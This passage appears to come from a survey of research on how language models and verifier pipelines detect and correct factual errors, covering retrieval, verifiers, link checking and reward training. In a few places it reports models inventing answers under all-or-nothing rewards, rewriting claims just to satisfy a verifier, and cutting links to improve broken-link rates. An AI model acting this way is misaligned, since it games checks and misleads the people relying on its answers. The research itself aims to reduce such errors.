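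A model may fail to correct its own error even when given a passage that contains the right answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected wrong answers that four open models had given from memory. They then asked the questions again and supplied passages containing the right answer, with or without the model's earlier answer in the conversation. When the earlier answer appeared as a confident statement, Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 percentage points lower than with the passages alone. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Here, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it repeated the error.

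Pagadala and colleagues also let two models search for themselves. When each search showed 20 results instead of five, the models found the right document 8.6 percentage points more often, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. Listing the right page first also helped little, because the models often did not open the decisive source. Putting the decisive passage directly in the prompt, instead of an uninformative one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. The evidence clearly caused these last gains, although they come from only about 25 questions per model. Nemotron still used up its searches without answering in 19 of 51 attempts.

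### Finding the error but choosing the wrong correction

A system can have good evidence and still choose a bad correction. Mask-to-Correct+, the system of Santra and colleagues, makes several copies of a claim and blanks out a different part of each. It retrieves evidence with several search methods, and a language model fills in the blanks. For each search method, the system picks the candidate with the highest score:

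score = λ × (how strongly the evidence supports the candidate) + (1 − λ) × (ROUGE-L between the candidate and the original claim)

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The similarity term discourages unnecessary changes. The search methods then vote on the final correction.

With Qwen2.5 32B, the system corrected claims from the data that Thorne and Vlachos used and scored 50.7 on SARI, which compares edits with a reference. The same model scored 43.2 when it corrected the claims from memory. A version without voting scored 51.3 with hand-picked evidence, so better evidence would have added little by this measure.

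The selection rule caused some of the remaining errors. For the false claim "The Giver is a TV show", the candidates included the correct "The Giver is a film" and the unchanged claim. The evidence score was 0.997 for the film and 0.975 for the TV show, while ROUGE-L was 0.767 for the film and 1 for the TV show. With equal weights, the totals are 0.88 and 0.99, so the rule selects the false claim. It would select the correct one only if the evidence weight λ were above about 0.91. An unchanged claim always has the highest possible similarity, and here the two evidence scores were too close to offset that advantage.

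Voting also failed in some cases. For a claim about the number of Mormons, one candidate had the right figure, 15,882,417, but most search methods led to other answers and the system chose 64,123. On 100 scientific claims, the best single search method scored 41.7 and voting scored 38.5.

In another case, the system changed "LinkedIn is based in Spain" to "LinkedIn is not based in Spain". It found the error and produced a true sentence, but didn't give the correct country, the United States.

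Many systems delete claims they cannot correct. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports an experiment on 916 answers in which a verifier marked 3,014 of 7,926 claims for repair. A model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and 913 passed a final check. The system replaced another 459 claims with text from the sources and deleted the remaining 1,642, or 54% of the marked claims, even though it was designed to rewrite them.

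### When the verifier is wrong

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked by hand the decisions of the verifier, the model that decides which claims are false. In most evaluations, those decisions go unchecked. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. The verifier, a smaller model called GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each general medical claim with five passages from European treatment guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, and the loop repeated up to three times. The researchers ran each question three times with each of four ways of retrieving passages, for 1,920 runs.

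The verifier marked 606 claims in the original answers as refuted, but only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. The same claim often appeared in several runs, so Masimov and colleagues grouped the 606 into 160 distinct claims. The table shows what happened to the 59 that contradicted the guidelines and the 75 that agreed with them.

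| Outcome | Contradicted the guidelines | Agreed with the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

The system corrected 64% of the false claims it caught, which is much better than models usually do from memory. However, it also turned 15 correct claims into errors, about two for every five errors it repaired. When the verifier refutes a correct claim, the rewriting model has no error to fix, so it may change a correct number or weaken the claim until the verifier no longer refutes it.

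Depending on the retrieval method, 85% to 95% of the loops ended with no refuted claims. These answers satisfied the verifier but could still be wrong. A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verifier's decisions and found five errors. One claim gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, while the guideline gives 170. The estimated error rate, adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, is 3.2%, with an uncertainty interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

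At that rate, the verifier probably missed about 450 errors among the 14,274 claims it accepted, more than the 284 it caught. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 95 to 963. Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers, but this figure counts only claims that the verifier still refuted at the end. If all 450 missed errors remained, each in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one.

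A stronger verifier would help somewhat. When GPT-5.4 rechecked the 606 refuted claims, it confirmed 82% of the real errors but also refuted 48% of the claims that agreed with the guidelines. Disagreement between the two models was a more useful signal. Among the accepted claims that the physician reviewed, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%, though they would also refute more correct claims.

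### Invented references

A program can check whether a web address works by trying to open it, which is easier than checking whether a medical claim is true. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined links in answers from ten systems with web search. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. They looked these up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all links were invented, though some of these may have led to real pages that the archive never saved.

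Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that runs these checks, and had them answer 435 questions and correct their own links.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The tool checks the links, but the model has to act on the results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken.

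Some of the improvement may come from citing fewer links. In an earlier run on the full set of 2,177 questions, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46.4 links per question, compared with 11.1 when it had the tool. Claude's average fell from 28.3 to 18.4, and Gemini's only from 10.7 to 9.7. The runs differed in other ways, but a model can lower its share of broken links by removing them instead of replacing them with correct ones. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits.

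A working link shows only that a page exists. The page may be unrelated to the claim or even contradict it. Checking this requires a verifier to read the page, and that verifier may also be unreliable.

### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train a model on examples of corrections. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a small Granite model on VELI5 to correct answers in a single step. The trained model raised precision on VELI5 for answers from all four models, but by less than the full FactCorrector system did. The gains were smaller on other kinds of text.

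Reinforcement learning instead has the model try different responses and rewards the good ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Answer or to Abstain* that this scoring encourages models with search tools to invent answers when the search fails. They added a reward for declining to answer, adjusted to how well the model could answer each question. Among the questions the model answered, the share it got right rose by up to 10.3 percentage points, though it gave slightly fewer right answers in total.

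In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to correct or retract its own claims. They used probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. One probe finds factual claims as the model writes, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must choose to keep, retract or correct it, and write a suitable response.

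Two further probes supplied the main part of the reward. To train them, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade sample responses using web search. A correction passed if it identified the mistake and gave a specific, true replacement. A retraction only had to identify the false claim and express uncertainty about it. The probes learned to predict these grades from Gemma's activations, at about a hundredth of the cost of grading every response with Gemini. The reward also depended on whether the response was readable and on topic. Because retracting is easier, the researchers adjusted the rewards to steer the model towards three corrections for every two retractions.

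The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 13 percentage points of this came from correcting or retracting claims the model had already made, and another 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, after which the model made fewer false claims in the rest of the text. The model also made about 7% fewer factual claims overall, which can explain only a small part of the reduction.

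The probes caught 56% of the false claims that the trained model still made. The system corrected 22% of the caught claims, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so it supplied the right fact for only about 12% of all the false claims (0.56 × 0.22). Gemini graded the final results with much the same method that produced the training grades, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect both.

Gemma could not search the web when it corrected its claims, so the right facts had to come from its own memory. Web search affected only the grades used in training. Training caused only part of the reduction in false claims. The untrained model already made roughly 30% fewer false claims when it was given the same probes and its responses were inserted into the text.
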